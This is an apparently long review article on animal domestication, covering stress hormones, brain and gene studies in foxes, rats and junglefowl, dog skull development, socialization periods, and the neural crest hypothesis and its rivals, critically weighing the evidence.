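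In chickens, the difference may lie in how the pituitary responds to CRH. According to Simpson, the gene for a CRH receptor that inhibits the stress response is more active in White Leghorns, a breed kept for its eggs, than in red junglefowl. The pituitary genes that differ in chickens are not the ones that differ in foxes, so a weaker stress response seems to have evolved in more than one way.

*To Tame a Songbird* found stronger signs of selection near genes linked to stress hormones in the wild munia than in the domesticated Bengalese finch. One of these genes, *TBX19*, is active in the pituitary cells that will later make POMC. Natural selection may therefore still maintain the stress response in wild birds but have weakened in caged ones, a change known as relaxed selection. However, a genome comparison cannot show how strongly a finch reacts when frightened.

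### Rabbit and junglefowl brains

The HPA axis starts in the hypothalamus, but other brain regions influence whether an animal treats something as a threat. The amygdala, deep in each side of the brain, helps the animal learn about danger and respond to it. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can dampen that response.

*Changes in brain architecture are consistent with altered fear processing in domestic rabbits* (Brusini et al., 2018) compares magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of domestic and wild rabbits. Relative to overall brain size, the domestic rabbits had a smaller amygdala and a larger medial prefrontal cortex. Their white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions, also differed. Water normally diffuses more easily along these fibres than across them, and this difference was smaller in the domestic rabbits. The researchers took this as a sign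 of less intact connections and reduced processing, but fewer fibres, thinner insulation around them or more crossing fibres could produce the same result.

Tame animals do not always have a smaller amygdala, the region that drives fear. The rabbit results suggest that domestication shrinks the amygdala and enlarges the region that restrains fear, but *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness* found parts of both regions enlarged in both the tame and the aggressive lines of foxes.

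A study of red junglefowl shows how much such findings can depend on the method. In *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, Katajamaa and Jensen (2020) weighed the brains of 36 five-week-old chicks, half from a line bred for low fear of humans and half from one bred for high fear. After ten generations of selection, the low-fear chicks had heavier brains but much heavier bodies, so their brains were a smaller percentage of their body weight. But larger birds usually have proportionally smaller brains, and there was no significant difference in brain size between the lines after adjusting for body weight (*p* = 0.92).

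The brainstem, which controls basic functions such as breathing, made up a smaller share of the brain in low-fear chicks, but this difference also disappeared after adjustment for the weight of the rest of the brain. With the same adjustment, there was weak evidence of a larger cerebrum, the main upper part of the brain, in low-fear chicks (*p* = 0.055). Low-fear adults from the same selection experiment had instead shown a smaller cerebrum and a relatively larger cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. Katajamaa and Jensen suggest that the regions grow at different rates, which could explain the mismatch between chicks and adults. They found no link between the brain changes and the birds' behaviour.

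### Aggression-linked neurons in foxes

A brain region can also stay the same size while the mix of cells in it changes. In a study published in *Current Biology* in November 2026, Eirene Markenscoff-Papadimitriou of Cornell University and her colleagues looked for such a change in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small area near the base of the brain. They thinly sliced nine preserved brains, three each from tame, aggressive and wild foxes, and used fluorescent labels to find neurons that make estrogen receptor alpha, a protein through which cells respond to the hormone estrogen. *Cornell study finds fewer aggression-linked neurons in tame foxes* (2026) reports that tame foxes had fewer of these neurons than either aggressive or wild foxes.

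The researchers chose these cells because of experiments on mice. When scientists use light to switch on certain neurons of this type, a mouse immediately attacks another mouse. Earlier work had suggested that only male mice needed the cells for aggression, but *Esr1+ cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus control female aggression* found that females need them too.

The tame line most likely lost some of these neurons, because both the aggressive and the wild foxes had more of them. Fur farming alone cannot explain the tame foxes' low count, since the aggressive foxes come from the same farm stock.

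Nine brains can still provide good evidence if the difference is large. If breeding had no effect, the three tame foxes would have the three lowest counts only once in 84 times. But as with the white patches, the difference could have arisen by chance in this one line, and examining more brains from the same line would not rule that out.

Infobae's *Científicos descubrieron diferencias en el cerebro de zorros mansos y agresivos* (2026) notes that the researchers did not switch any neurons on or off in foxes, so the study does not show that losing these cells makes a fox docile. The age at which the difference appears is also unknown. The link to the mouse experiments is loose, because those mice attacked other mice, whereas the breeders in Siberia selected foxes by how they behaved toward people. A fox that no longer bites people might still fight other foxes as fiercely as before.

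### Gene activity in different species

If domestication changed behaviour in the same way every time, the same genes might have become more or less active in the brains of different domestic animals. Albert and colleagues tested this in the frontal cortex, which is involved in social behaviour, using five or six animals of each kind. They also included the tame and aggressive rats from Novosibirsk.

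| Comparison | Genes measured | Genes that differed in activity |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and wolves | 19,228 | 30 |
| Pigs and wild boar | 15,522 | 75 |
| Domestic and wild rabbits | 17,262 | 31 |
| Guinea pigs and wild cavies | 16,755 | 1,513 |
| Tame and aggressive rats | 19,306 | 28 |

The figure for guinea pigs is probably large because they are only distantly related to the cavies. The lists for dogs, pigs and rabbits had no genes in common. This rules out a large shared set of genes, but the lists are too short to be good evidence about whether a small one exists. Two lists of 30 genes drawn at random from 17,000 would share a gene only about one time in twenty.

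A more sensitive analysis pooled dogs, pigs and rabbits with their wild relatives. For a typical gene, 70% of the variation in activity came from differences between the three pairs, and only about 4% from whether the animal was domestic or wild. Albert and colleagues found suggestive evidence that a few genes changed in the same direction in several species, including *SOX6* and *PROM1*, which influence brain development. But among the genes whose activity differed between domestic and wild animals, none in dogs or pigs and only one in rabbits lay in a part of the genome that bore signs of selection during domestication. Many of the differences in activity may therefore be side effects of changes elsewhere in the genome, or of how the animals lived.

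The frontal cortex might also be the wrong region to study, since the hypothalamus controls stress hormones more directly. In the foxes, Rosenfeld (2019) found genes whose activity differed in the same direction in the hypothalamus and two other brain regions. These genes take part in processes that happen throughout the body, such as cell division and carbohydrate processing, so they do little to explain why a fox is calm.

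*A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes* (Chadaeva, Kozhemyakina and colleagues, 2024) covers four deeper brain regions in the tame and aggressive rats, including the hypothalamus. After about 90 generations of selection, 112 genes differed in activity in at least one region, and seven differed in all four. The researchers linked 26 of the genes to the rats' behaviour because their activity followed the main division between the two lines. But after 90 generations apart, the lines also differ by chance, and any gene affected by a chance difference would follow the same division. A gene that differs in every region may simply have a variant that is common in one line and rare in the other. Crossing the lines, as other researchers did to separate tameness from white spotting, is a better way to find out which genes affect behaviour.

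### Fear of people and fear of other things

The hormone studies of foxes don't separate tameness from a general loss of wariness, because in each study people caught, restrained or confined the animals. Even taking a resting blood sample requires handling the fox. The guinea pigs faced unfamiliar surroundings, so their weaker response suggests a change in more than their fear of people. The brain scans, neuron counts and gene comparisons did not test fear.

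The best evidence on this question comes from the junglefowl. Katajamaa and Jensen report that in their population, selection for low fear of humans does not seem to have reduced other kinds of fear. They tested one such fear with a harmless flash of blue light, which startles young chicks. They showed 40 eight-day-old chicks, half from each line, five flashes on one day and ten on the next. Another 19 chicks saw only the second day's flashes. The researchers scored each reaction on a scale from no response through wild flapping to freezing.

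Chicks from both the low-fear and high-fear lines startled strongly at their first flash of light, and those without earlier experience calmed down at a similar speed. On the second day, among chicks that had seen the light before, the low-fear ones reacted less than the high-fear ones, which behaved much as if the light were new to them. This suggests that selection for tameness changed how well a bird remembers that something is harmless, without weakening its initial alarm.

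The statistics in the paper do not match this account. The text reports a significant difference between the lines in the experienced chicks, but the accompanying test results are significant only for the inexperienced chicks. Misplaced numbers could explain this, but until someone repeats the experiment, the evidence for a change in fear memory is weak.

If the effect is real, it would suit birds that live among people, where most sudden noises and movements are harmless. A wild bird that relaxed as quickly might fail to react to real danger. The change also seems specific to fear, since the two lines remembered equally well which of two compartments had held mealworms. But the chicks had only five 30-second visits to each compartment, compared with a recommended 25 to 30 minutes of training, so this test could easily have missed a difference.

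Tameness can also increase because animals become more interested in people. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* describes mice bred for active tameness, the tendency to approach and touch a human hand. The researchers tested this separately from passive tameness, which is how readily a mouse accepts being touched. After 27 generations, two selected groups spent longer in contact with the hand than closely related unselected mice. Selection also raised blood levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Because both groups changed in the same direction, chance is a less likely explanation here than in the foxes or junglefowl.

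## Whether domesticated animals keep juvenile traits

Young mammals often approach things that adults of their species would avoid, and so do tame animals. Many dogs also have a puppy's short face and broad skull. Biologists have long suggested that these similarities share a cause, and that a domestic animal is in some ways a wild one that never fully grows up. Belyaev proposed one version of this idea, in which selection for calmness shifts the timing of development.

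### How a change in timing produces a juvenile adult

Heterochrony is a change in the timing or rate of development compared with an ancestor's. Memorial University's *Four Models of Heterochrony (after Futuyma 1986)* shows four ways this can alter a growth curve. Longer or faster growth exaggerates adult features, while shorter or slower growth leaves juvenile features in the adult. Biologists call the juvenile result paedomorphosis, or "child shape".

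Slower development is called neoteny. Growth can also stop early because the animal becomes sexually mature sooner, which is called progenesis. For a simple example, suppose that a wolf's muzzle lengthens at a steady rate *r* until growth stops at age *T*, and give the adult wolf's muzzle a score of 100. At any age *t* up to *T*, the score is

score = *r* × *t*,

and after that it stays the same. The numbers below are invented.

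| Animal | Growth per month | Growth stops at | Score at 3 months | Adult score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral wolf | 10 | 10 months | 30 | 100 |
| Descendant with neoteny | 6 | 10 months | 18 | 60 |
| Descendant with early maturity | 10 | 6 months | 30 | 60 |

Both descendants end up with the muzzle of a six-month-old wolf, so their adult skulls look the same. At three months, the neotenic animal is behind the wolf, but not the early-maturing one. Researchers therefore need skulls from young animals of known age to tell the two apart. They also need these skulls to detect an animal that was behind as a puppy but caught up later.

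A smaller body can also produce a juvenile face. As a wolf grows, its face lengthens faster than its skull as a whole, while its braincase grows more slowly. Suppose muzzle length rose with the 1.2 power of skull size (another invented figure). A dog with half the wolf's skull size would then have a muzzle 0.5^1.2 = 0.44 times as long, or 13% shorter relative to its skull. People who bred dogs only for small size would therefore get shorter faces for that skull size too.

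### Skull growth in dogs and wolves

Wayne (1986), in *Cranial Morphology of Domestic and Wild Canids*, compared the skulls of dog breeds and wild canids and used data on growing dogs to look for the cause of the differences. Most small breeds had juvenile proportions in certain features. Breeds differed from one another as much as many genera of wild canids do. Wayne linked this variety to how much a dog's skull changes during growth. A puppy's muzzle lengthens a great deal while a kitten's skull changes little, so altering growth can produce many more skull shapes in dogs than in cats.

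Small breeds alone are a poor guide to domestication in general. *Research Disproves Belief that Dogs are Juvenile Wolves*, from the College of the Holy Cross, describes a broader comparison by the biologist Abby Drake in 2011. Drake recorded 64 landmarks on the skulls of more than 600 adult dogs and 400 wolves ranging from pups to adults, and scaled the skulls to the same size. The adult dogs did not match the wolf pups in the shape of the face or braincase. They should have matched if a dog were just a wolf that stopped growing early.

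A dissertation, *Cranial Allometry and the Evolution of the Domestic Dog*, seems to contradict this. It placed dogs closer to juvenile wolves than to any group of adults, and attributed the juvenile look to a rapid change in body size. But both results can be true, because a dog's skull can resemble a young wolf's more than an adult's and still have a shape that no wolf has at any age. Prehistoric dogs from North America and northern Europe show such a mixture. According to *Size, shape and development in the evolution of the domestic dog* (1992), the length of the front of their skulls scales with size as in wild canids, but the widths do not.

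Geiger, Evin and colleagues (2017), in *Neomorphosis and heterochrony of skull shape in dog domestication*, included young dogs, which Drake had not. They measured 39 wolves and 71 dogs, including 34 juveniles. They avoided flat-faced breeds and chose German shepherds, Afghan hounds, Akitas, dingoes, New Guinea singing dogs, pointing dogs from the early nineteenth century and prehistoric dogs from Switzerland. For wolves and five of the dog groups, they traced the path of skull shape from juvenile to adult. A dog with new features would lie to one side of the wolf's path, while a dog with a juvenile skull would lie further back along it.

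Dogs differed from wolves in both ways. Their skulls had features unlike a wolf's soon after birth and kept them into adulthood. Young dogs also resembled wolves younger than themselves. Akita puppies had clearly more juvenile skulls than wolf pups of the same age; the youngest Akita was 12 days old and the youngest wolf 13 days. Pregnancy lasts about nine weeks in both animals, so a shorter pregnancy doesn't explain the difference. Geiger and colleagues infer that a dog's skull develops more slowly before or around birth.

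Many dogs' skulls later catch up with wolves' in development. Adult dingoes' skulls were more juvenile than adult wolves', but German shepherds' had developed about as far as wolves', and Afghan hounds' tended to develop further. A dog can therefore have a fully adult skull even if its skull developed slowly when it was a puppy.

The evidence for slower early development comes from only a few skulls of known age. The finding that dogs and wolves follow parallel paths is also uncertain, because the German shepherd sample included only two juveniles. For both German shepherds and pointing dogs, the test for a difference in direction gave *p* = 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

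### Skulls of other domestic mammals

If domestication generally kept animals juvenile, other species should show the same pattern. Sánchez-Villagra, Segura and colleagues (2017), in *On the lack of a universal pattern associated with mammalian domestication*, took 14 measurements of 1,128 skulls from 13 pairs of wild and domestic mammals. They avoided specialized breeds, such as short-snouted ones.

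| Skull growth in the domestic animal | Species |
|---|---|
| Ends sooner than in the wild relative | Dog, cat, ferret, llama |
| Continues further | Horse, goat, sheep, rabbit |
| No difference in extent | Mink, pig, Bactrian camel, guinea pig, alpaca |

In four of the 13 pairs, growth continued further. This tends to exaggerate adult features, which is the opposite of what paedomorphosis predicts. The researchers used skull size in place of age, so they could not tell slow growth from growth that stopped early. Even so, they found no single pattern that could explain domestic skulls in general.

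Domestic pigs have also acquired new skull shapes. In *A test for paedomorphism in domestic pig cranial morphology*, Evin, Owen and colleagues compared 138 wild boar with 106 domestic pigs at three stages of growth and found that their skulls develop differently. The size of the face relative to the braincase fit the juvenile pattern, but most of the other differences did not.

### Signals, play and begging

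An animal could have an adult skull and still behave like a juvenile. In *Paedomorphosis affects agonistic visual signals of domestic dogs*, Goodwin, Bradshaw and Wickens (1997) looked for this in the signals of dominance and submission that dogs share with wolves. They watched single-breed groups of ten breeds, chosen to vary widely in their resemblance to wolves, and had 14 dog behaviour counsellors rate how wolf-like each breed looked. In general, the breeds that looked more like wolves used more of the wolf's signals. Siberian huskies used 15, while Cavalier King Charles spaniels used only two.

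The researchers then checked when each signal first appears in wolves. The breeds with the fewest signals mostly used those that wolf pups show before they are 20 days old. This is some of the best evidence for juvenile behaviour in adult dogs, because random losses would have removed early and late signals alike.

However, something else may explain why the losses weren't random. A spaniel with hanging ears and long fur can't prick its ears or visibly raise its hackles, however mature its brain is. If the signals wolves develop later depend more on such body parts, breeding for looks could produce the same pattern. The spaniel and the husky are also both domesticated, so the difference between them arose after their ancestors had become dogs.

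*The relationship of adult morphology and early social signalling* (2009) reports that, in 40 litters of 32 breeds, puppies of breeds that look unlike wolves as adults signalled about as often as puppies of other breeds. This does not contradict Goodwin and colleagues, who studied the range of signals in a breed rather than how often puppies use them. If some breeds stop developing new signals early, the difference should appear only as their puppies grow up.

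Some dogs may also keep juvenile play into adulthood. According to the 2016 review by Sánchez-Villagra and colleagues, wild canids hunt in a fixed sequence of orienting towards prey, staring at it, stalking, chasing, seizing and killing it. Herding dogs such as border collies keep parts of this sequence. Dogs bred to guard livestock generally show none of it and instead play socially with other animals, as pups do before they begin to hunt. Many of these guard dogs also have a puppy's broad head and floppy ears.

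But a shepherd cannot use a guard dog that stalks sheep, so breeders had a strong reason to remove hunting behaviour directly. That could explain why guard dogs don't hunt, even if their development did not slow in general. Herding dogs still have much of this behaviour, which shows that breeders can change it in one kind of dog and leave much of it in another.

The tamest Siberian foxes beg for attention by whining and licking, much as cubs seek care from their mothers, but the experimenters selected for these actions directly. The spread of these actions shows that selection can make juvenile behaviour common in adults, but not that the foxes stayed juvenile in other ways.

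### The socialization period

The socialization period is the stage when a young animal readily accepts new beings as companions. *A Descriptive Methodology for Studying the Ontogeny of Object Play* summarizes the stages that Scott and Fuller described in five dog breeds. Puppies are blind and deaf for about their first two weeks. By about three weeks they can see, hear and startle, and the socialization period begins. It lasts until about 12 weeks, and a juvenile period follows until sexual maturity at six months to a year.

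A puppy in the socialization period approaches unfamiliar things and learns that they are harmless. The period ends gradually as the puppy's fear responses mature and it begins to avoid new things before it can learn that they are harmless. If fear matures later, the puppy has more time to get used to people.

*Dogs, but Not Wolves, Lose Their Sensitivity Toward Novelty With Age* (Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Temrin, 2019) collects the ages for dogs and wolves from earlier studies. The ages for foxes come from Trut's 1999 account of the Siberian experiment.

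| Animal | Reported age when fear of new things appears |
|---|---|
| Wolf | 4–8 weeks, depending on the study |
| Dog | About 8 weeks, with differences between breeds |
| Unselected farm fox | About 6 weeks |
| Tame fox | 9 weeks or later |

The fox comparison is more convincing than the one between wolves and dogs because both fox populations came from the same farm stock and lived at the same institute. The figures for wolves overlap with those for dogs, and many of the wolf studies were short or covered isolated animals or a single litter.

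Two later studies tested young wolves and dogs directly. In *Motivational Factors Underlying Problem Solving*, researchers watched 17 wolf and 18 dog puppies for signs of stress. At six weeks, 44% of the wolves and 38% of the dogs showed signs of stress, and at eight weeks, 67% and 17% did. This fits with fear rising earlier in wolves, but the study found no difference between wolves and dogs in behaviour that indicates fear more specifically, or in how soon they touched a new object.

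Hansen Wheat and colleagues followed puppies for longer, hand-raising 13 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies in the same way from ten days old, with people present around the clock for the first two months. Every four weeks from the age of 6 to 26 weeks, each puppy spent up to ten minutes in a familiar room with a new object, such as an upturned wheelbarrow or a moving mechanical dog. The researchers measured how long the puppy took to come within a metre of the object.

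Wolves and dogs did not differ detectably at 6, 10 or 14 weeks. From 18 weeks the dogs approached sooner, because they had become bolder while the wolves had hardly changed. The difference appeared after the usual socialization period, and the researchers found no sign that fear started later in dogs.

The tests were four weeks apart, so they could have missed a short delay around eight weeks of age. Slow approaches were only weakly associated with visible signs of fear (a rank correlation of 0.19), so the time to approach measured more than fear. The tests also used objects rather than people, so a puppy that was bold with a wheelbarrow could still have been wary of strangers.

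### A longer socialization period or a general juvenile state

A longer socialization period explains tameness better than a general juvenile state does. It is a form of heterochrony, a change in the timing of development, but it affects only fear and social learning, so the rest of the animal can still mature normally. This fits the evidence that many adult dogs do not have juvenile skulls.

No single change in timing fits the other evidence. If neoteny slowed development throughout the body, sexual maturity should come later, but the tame foxes matured about a month earlier than the unselected ones. Geiger and colleagues also note that the socialization period starts earlier in tame foxes and in dogs than in their untamed or wild relatives. Early maturity alone would not explain why young puppies' skulls lag behind those of wolves. Dogs may not have an inherited tendency to mature early,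 since captive wolves living outside a normal pack can mature at nine months, about the same age as dogs.

A longer socialization period would also explain why dogs need less contact with people than wolves do. Wolves need intense early socialization, and even then they trust particular caregivers and do not easily extend that trust to strangers (Tancredi and Cardinali, 2023, *Being a Dog*). Dogs still need some contact. *Inadequate socialisation, inactivity, and urban living environment are associated with social fearfulness*, a survey of 6,000 pet dogs, found that poor socialization between seven weeks and four months had the strongest association with fear of strangers and of other dogs. Fearfulness may partly cause poor socialization, because owners may take a bold puppy out more often than a timid one.

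The period may not have a sharp end, either. In *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear*, dogs that had bad experiences in their first six months were on average more fearful and aggressive than dogs that had them later. So experience can still matter well after 12 weeks, which makes it harder to compare the period's length between animals.

Part of tameness must have a cause other than delayed fear. The Siberian pup Ember wagged his tail at Trut at three weeks, when even ordinary farm foxes do not yet fear new things, so a delay in fear cannot explain why he was friendlier than other pups of that age. It also cannot easily explain why the huskies became bolder than the wolves at 18 weeks, although both had lived closely with people since they were ten days old.

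Some of the difference between dogs and wolves may come from changes in wolves. Tancredi and Cardinali note that Arctic wolves, which people have never hunted, show very little fear of humans. Elsewhere, centuries of hunting may have removed the boldest wolves, so today's wolves could be warier than the wolves dogs descend from.

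## The neural crest hypothesis and its rivals

A longer socialization period can help explain why a domestic animal is tame, but not why it has white patches. Wilkins and colleagues proposed in 2014 that tameness and traits like white patches occur together because the tissues behind them all depend on neural crest cells, a group of cells in the embryo. People who bred from tame animals would have unknowingly favoured those with slightly fewer of these cells, which would also have changed the animals' colour, ears and face. Johnsson and colleagues, who think the idea implausible, call it arguably the most popular explanation of the genetics of early domestication.

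### How a shortage of cells could change many traits

Early in development, a sheet of cells along the back of a vertebrate embryo folds into a tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord. Neural crest cells form where the edges of the fold meet. They detach from the cells around them and migrate through the head and trunk, where they multiply and form many kinds of tissue.

A tissue might end up with too few cells because the embryo makes fewer of them, they migrate poorly or they multiply less once they arrive. Wilkins and colleagues suspect that migration matters most. White patches are especially common on the paws, the tip of the tail and the middle of the belly, which are far from where the cells start.

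| Trait | What neural crest cells contribute | Proposed effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Tameness | Adrenal medulla and sympathetic nerve clusters | Weaker fight-or-flight response |
| White patches | Pigment cells | Areas of skin without pigment cells |
| Shorter face | Bone and cartilage of the jaws and face | Smaller jaws and snout |
| Smaller teeth | Cells that form the largest part of each tooth | Less tooth material |
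| Floppy ears | Some of the ear's cartilage | Ears too soft to stand up |
| Smaller brain | No brain cells, but a signal that keeps some of them alive | More cell death in the developing forebrain |

Curly tails don't fit this scheme, as Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge. The brain fits only indirectly, because it develops from the neural tube rather than the neural crest. When researchers removed neural crest cells from the heads of chick embryos, large parts of the forebrain and midbrain failed to develop. The removal cut off a growth signal called FGF8, and many young brain cells died without it. A mild shortage of neural crest cells might therefore weaken the signal a little and leave the animal with a slightly smaller brain. But the experiments removed the cells altogether, so they don't show that a mild shortage affects the brain, and Wilkins and colleagues call this part of their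 proposal hypothetical.

The link between neural crest cells and tameness is also less direct than it looks. Most of the hormonal evidence from tame animals concerns cortisol, which comes from the adrenal cortex. Unlike the adrenal medulla, the cortex does not develop from neural crest cells. Wilkins and colleagues reply that these cells influence the cortex as it develops. They note that tame foxes and rats have smaller adrenal glands, and that in foxes the difference appears before birth. They also suggest that tame foxes develop fear late because their adrenals mature slowly.

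The 2014 proposal centred on the adrenals, but the tame foxes' low ACTH levels suggest that the cause lies in the pituitary or the brain. The hypothesis could still explain this, because neural crest cells also contribute to the pituitary, as Gleeson and Wilson note.

### Many small genetic changes

Wilkins and colleagues expect domestication to involve dozens of genes rather than one, each with variants that slightly reduce its function, because animals that lack a working copy of an important neural crest gene often die. These variants would already exist in wild populations, and selection for tameness would bring them together. That would explain why tameness can spread within a few generations and why domestic species differ in the traits they show.

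Human genetic disorders provide some support for the neural crest hypothesis. Waardenburg syndrome, which often results from mutations in the gene *PAX3*, causes deafness and a white forelock, and sometimes an unusual skull shape. People with Treacher Collins syndrome have small jaws and malformed ears, and about 60% have missing or deformed teeth. Mowat-Wilson syndrome narrows the jaw, and doctors have described patients as happy and quick to smile. But the syndrome also causes intellectual disability and epilepsy, so the cheerful manner may come from changes in the brain rather than in the adrenals. Wilkins and colleagues know of no disorder or single mutation that reproduces the whole domestication syndrome.

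A mouse experiment provides a closer parallel. In one inbred strain, a *Pax3* variant usually causes a white patch on the belly and little else. Researchers crossed these mice with another mouse species, then crossed the offspring back to the original strain. Some of the resulting mice that carried the variant had shorter muzzles as well as varied white markings. One variant can therefore affect both coat colour and muzzle length, depending on an animal's other genes. The experiment did not test whether selection for tameness favours such variants.

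### Signs of selection near neural crest genes

When a favourable variant spreads quickly through a population, the DNA next to it on the chromosome spreads too. Most animals then carry the same version of that stretch, a pattern called a selective sweep. Geneticists have searched the genomes of dogs, cats, horses, camels and rabbits for this and other signs of selection, and some of the genes they found are neural crest genes.

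Johnsson and colleagues re-examined three of these scans and found the support for the hypothesis weak:

- In rabbits, the evidence consisted of two genes, *SOX2* and *PAX2*. *SOX2* keeps stem cells from specializing and actually inhibits the formation of neural crest cells. *PAX2* helps to organize the central nervous system, although a later study linked it to the neural crest as well.
- In dogs, three of the hundreds of gene categories that stood out involved Wnt signalling, which neural crest cells use. So do many other tissues, including the developing brain.
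- In the Siberian foxes, the evidence was two Wnt genes and a protocadherin, a type of protein that also helps nerve cells to connect.

Johnsson and colleagues compare labelling these genes as neural crest genes to calling everything French "Paris-associated". Selection on the brain alone could produce much the same list of genes.

The method is also poorly suited to the question. Scans for sweeps work best when one variant with a large effect has spread recently, whereas the hypothesis requires small shifts in many variants that were already present. A scan could therefore miss the changes that Wilkins and colleagues expect, so a negative result would also be weak evidence. The scans also include no information about the animals' traits, so they can't show that a selected variant made an animal tame, let alone that the same variant gave it a white patch.

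Rubio and Summers (2022), in *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome*, tried a more systematic comparison. They compared the sequences of 11 neural crest genes and 11 control genes involved in metabolism across 15 pairs of mammals, each a domestic species and a wild relative. The neural crest genes came from a list published by Wilkins and colleagues, leaving out several that affect colour patterns. The bonobo, which some researchers think domesticated itself, counted as domestic, with the chimpanzee as its wild relative.

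Some changes in a gene alter the protein it codes for and others don't. The usual measure of selection on a gene is

*dN*/*dS* = rate of changes that alter the protein ÷ rate of changes that leave it the same.

A ratio below 1 suggests that selection removes changes to the protein, and a ratio above 1 suggests that it favours them. Rubio and Summers tested whether this ratio differed between domestic and wild lineages at each codon, the three-letter unit of DNA that specifies one building block of a protein.

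Ten of the 11 neural crest genes had codons with a significantly higher ratio in domestic animals, 200 codons in total, while only two codons had a higher ratio in wild animals. Only three of the control genes showed any difference, at ten codons in total, all with a higher ratio in domestic animals. Rubio and Summers call their test conservative, because most signs of selection in domestic animals lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes.

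Domestication may not be the reason for this striking contrast. Rubio and Summers compared the guinea pig with the capybara, the pig with a peccary, and the cat with the leopard. These lineages separated millions of years before anyone kept livestock, so many of the changes on the "domestic" side probably occurred in wild animals. That doesn't explain the imbalance, because both sides of each pair have had the same time to change. But the control genes showed an imbalance in the same direction, so part of the cause may be a general difference between the two groups, or between their DNA records. The researchers had to piece together some of the wild sequences from genome searches.

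The test also detects any difference in the ratio, including one caused by weaker selection against harmful changes. A separate analysis found significant weakening in only one of the neural crest genes, *SOX10*, so weaker selection is a less likely explanation for the others. Finally, the figures are raw counts of codons, so a long gene such as *CHD7* has many more chances of a positive result than a short one.

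### A test on skulls

The front of a mammal's skull develops mainly from neural crest cells and much of the back from mesoderm, another embryonic tissue. If domestication disturbed the neural crest, it should have affected the bones at the front more. In *Modularity patterns in mammalian domestication*, Wilson, Balcarcel and colleagues (2021) tested this on 539 adult skulls from six pairs: dogs and wolves, pigs and wild boar, goats and bezoars, llamas and guanacos, alpacas and vicuñas, and domestic and Przewalski's horses. They recorded up to 62 landmarks on each skull and assigned each one to one of the two tissues.

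Skull shape varied more in the domestic animals than in their wild relatives in every pair except the horses, though the difference was not always significant. But the bones from the neural crest varied no more than those from mesoderm (*p* = 0.96 after correction for skull size). The researchers also measured how closely the landmarks within each group of bones varied together, expecting a weaker link in domestic animals. The link was weaker among neural crest bones than among mesoderm bones, but this was equally true of wild animals.

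Wilson and colleagues reasonably conclude that their results do not refute the hypothesis. A shortage of neural crest cells could make every domestic animal's face a little shorter without making faces more varied. Breeding for different looks could also increase variation throughout the skull and hide a smaller effect on the face. Still, they found no evidence in the skulls that domestication had affected the neural crest in particular.

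### Traits that separate when animals are crossed

Johnsson and colleagues object that several of the traits the neural crest hypothesis was meant to explain, such as floppy ears and short faces, are not universal among domestic animals. They add that even universal traits need not share a genetic cause, and that the evidence for the neural crest as that cause is weak and indirect.

Their argument about common causes depends on a distinction between genes and variants. Many neural crest genes are pleiotropic, meaning that they do several jobs in the body. But the hypothesis also requires that individual variants affect several domestication traits at once, and that selection favoured those variants during domestication. A variant that changes a gene's activity only in skin, for example, may alter coat colour and nothing else, even if the gene does many other jobs elsewhere in the body.

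Crossing experiments can test whether the same variant affects several traits. In the study of crossbred chickens, traits that at first seemed to share a variant turned out to depend on separate, linked ones. Linkage can therefore easily be mistaken for pleiotropy, but the study examined a sexual ornament and bone, so it did not directly test tameness and colour.

The cross between the Siberian tame and aggressive rats is more relevant because it included behaviour. Johnsson and colleagues report that domestication traits were only weakly linked in this cross, and that white spotting and low fear were not linked at all. If a few variants had wide effects, some places in the genome would be expected to control many other genes at once, but studies of gene activity in chickens and rats looked for such places and found none. In the foxes, mapping found one region associated with several aspects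 of tame behaviour, but did not address whether it also affects appearance.

These results are better evidence against a strong shared cause than against a weak one, because crosses of this kind often miss variants with small effects, and Wilkins and colleagues expect small effects. The rat results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, though, because white spotting is the trait most clearly connected to neural crest cells.

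Linkage might make different species change in similar ways. Different mammals share long, inherited stretches of chromosome with the genes in the same order. If a gene for behaviour sits next to a gene for colour in several species, selection on behaviour could also spread colour variants in each.

### What could refute the hypothesis

Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2021), in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained*, defended their idea. According to Gleeson and Wilson, they argued that their critics had misrepresented it, and cited the research it had inspired and the repeated findings of selection on neural crest genes. They also named three results that would refute it:

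1. removing neural crest cells from embryos does not produce the expected changes;
2. domestic embryos have as many neural crest cells as wild ones;
3. domestic animals have no mutations in neural crest genes.

Only the comparison of cell numbers is a demanding test. Experiments on chick embryos have already shown that removing neural crest cells disrupts the development of the face and forebrain. So many genes affect the neural crest that any two populations, domestic or not, are likely to differ in some of them.

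In their 2014 paper, Wilkins and colleagues suggested a good way to test how the cells behave. Researchers would label neural crest cells from domestic chickens, transplant them into red junglefowl embryos and watch whether they migrate and multiply as well as the junglefowl's own cells. If the transplanted cells do, the hypothesis is wrong. Johnsson and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that no one had yet published such a study, and suspected it was harder than it sounded. Wilkins and colleagues also proposed engineering mice with mildly reduced neural crest migration. If those mice turned out tame as well as spotted, that would be better evidence for the hypothesis than genome scans.

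### Thyroid hormones

The zoologist Susan Crockford had already proposed in 2000 that changes in thyroid hormones were the common cause. These hormones influence growth, metabolism and reproduction, so a change in how much an animal releases, or when, could alter many traits together. Under this hypothesis, the embryo's neural crest could be normal, and the differences would come from hormones that continue to act as the animal grows up. To test it, researchers could compare hormone levels in wild and domestic animals throughout development, then check whether giving domestic animals the wild hormone pattern makes them grow up more like wild ones.

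Wilkins compared the neural crest and thyroid hypotheses in 2017 and preferred the first, which was his own, mainly because genome studies had found changes in neural crest genes. If Johnsson and colleagues are right about how little those studies show, this argument against the thyroid hypothesis is much weaker. But the rat crosses are a problem for the thyroid hypothesis too, because a hormone that made animals both calm and spotted should have kept the two traits together.

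### Disrupted reproduction

Gleeson and Wilson argue that domestic animals resemble one another because domestication changes the conditions for reproduction in similar ways, so selection produces similar results. In their account, no genetic variant needs to affect several traits at once. They describe four pathways, two acting mainly on males and two on females.

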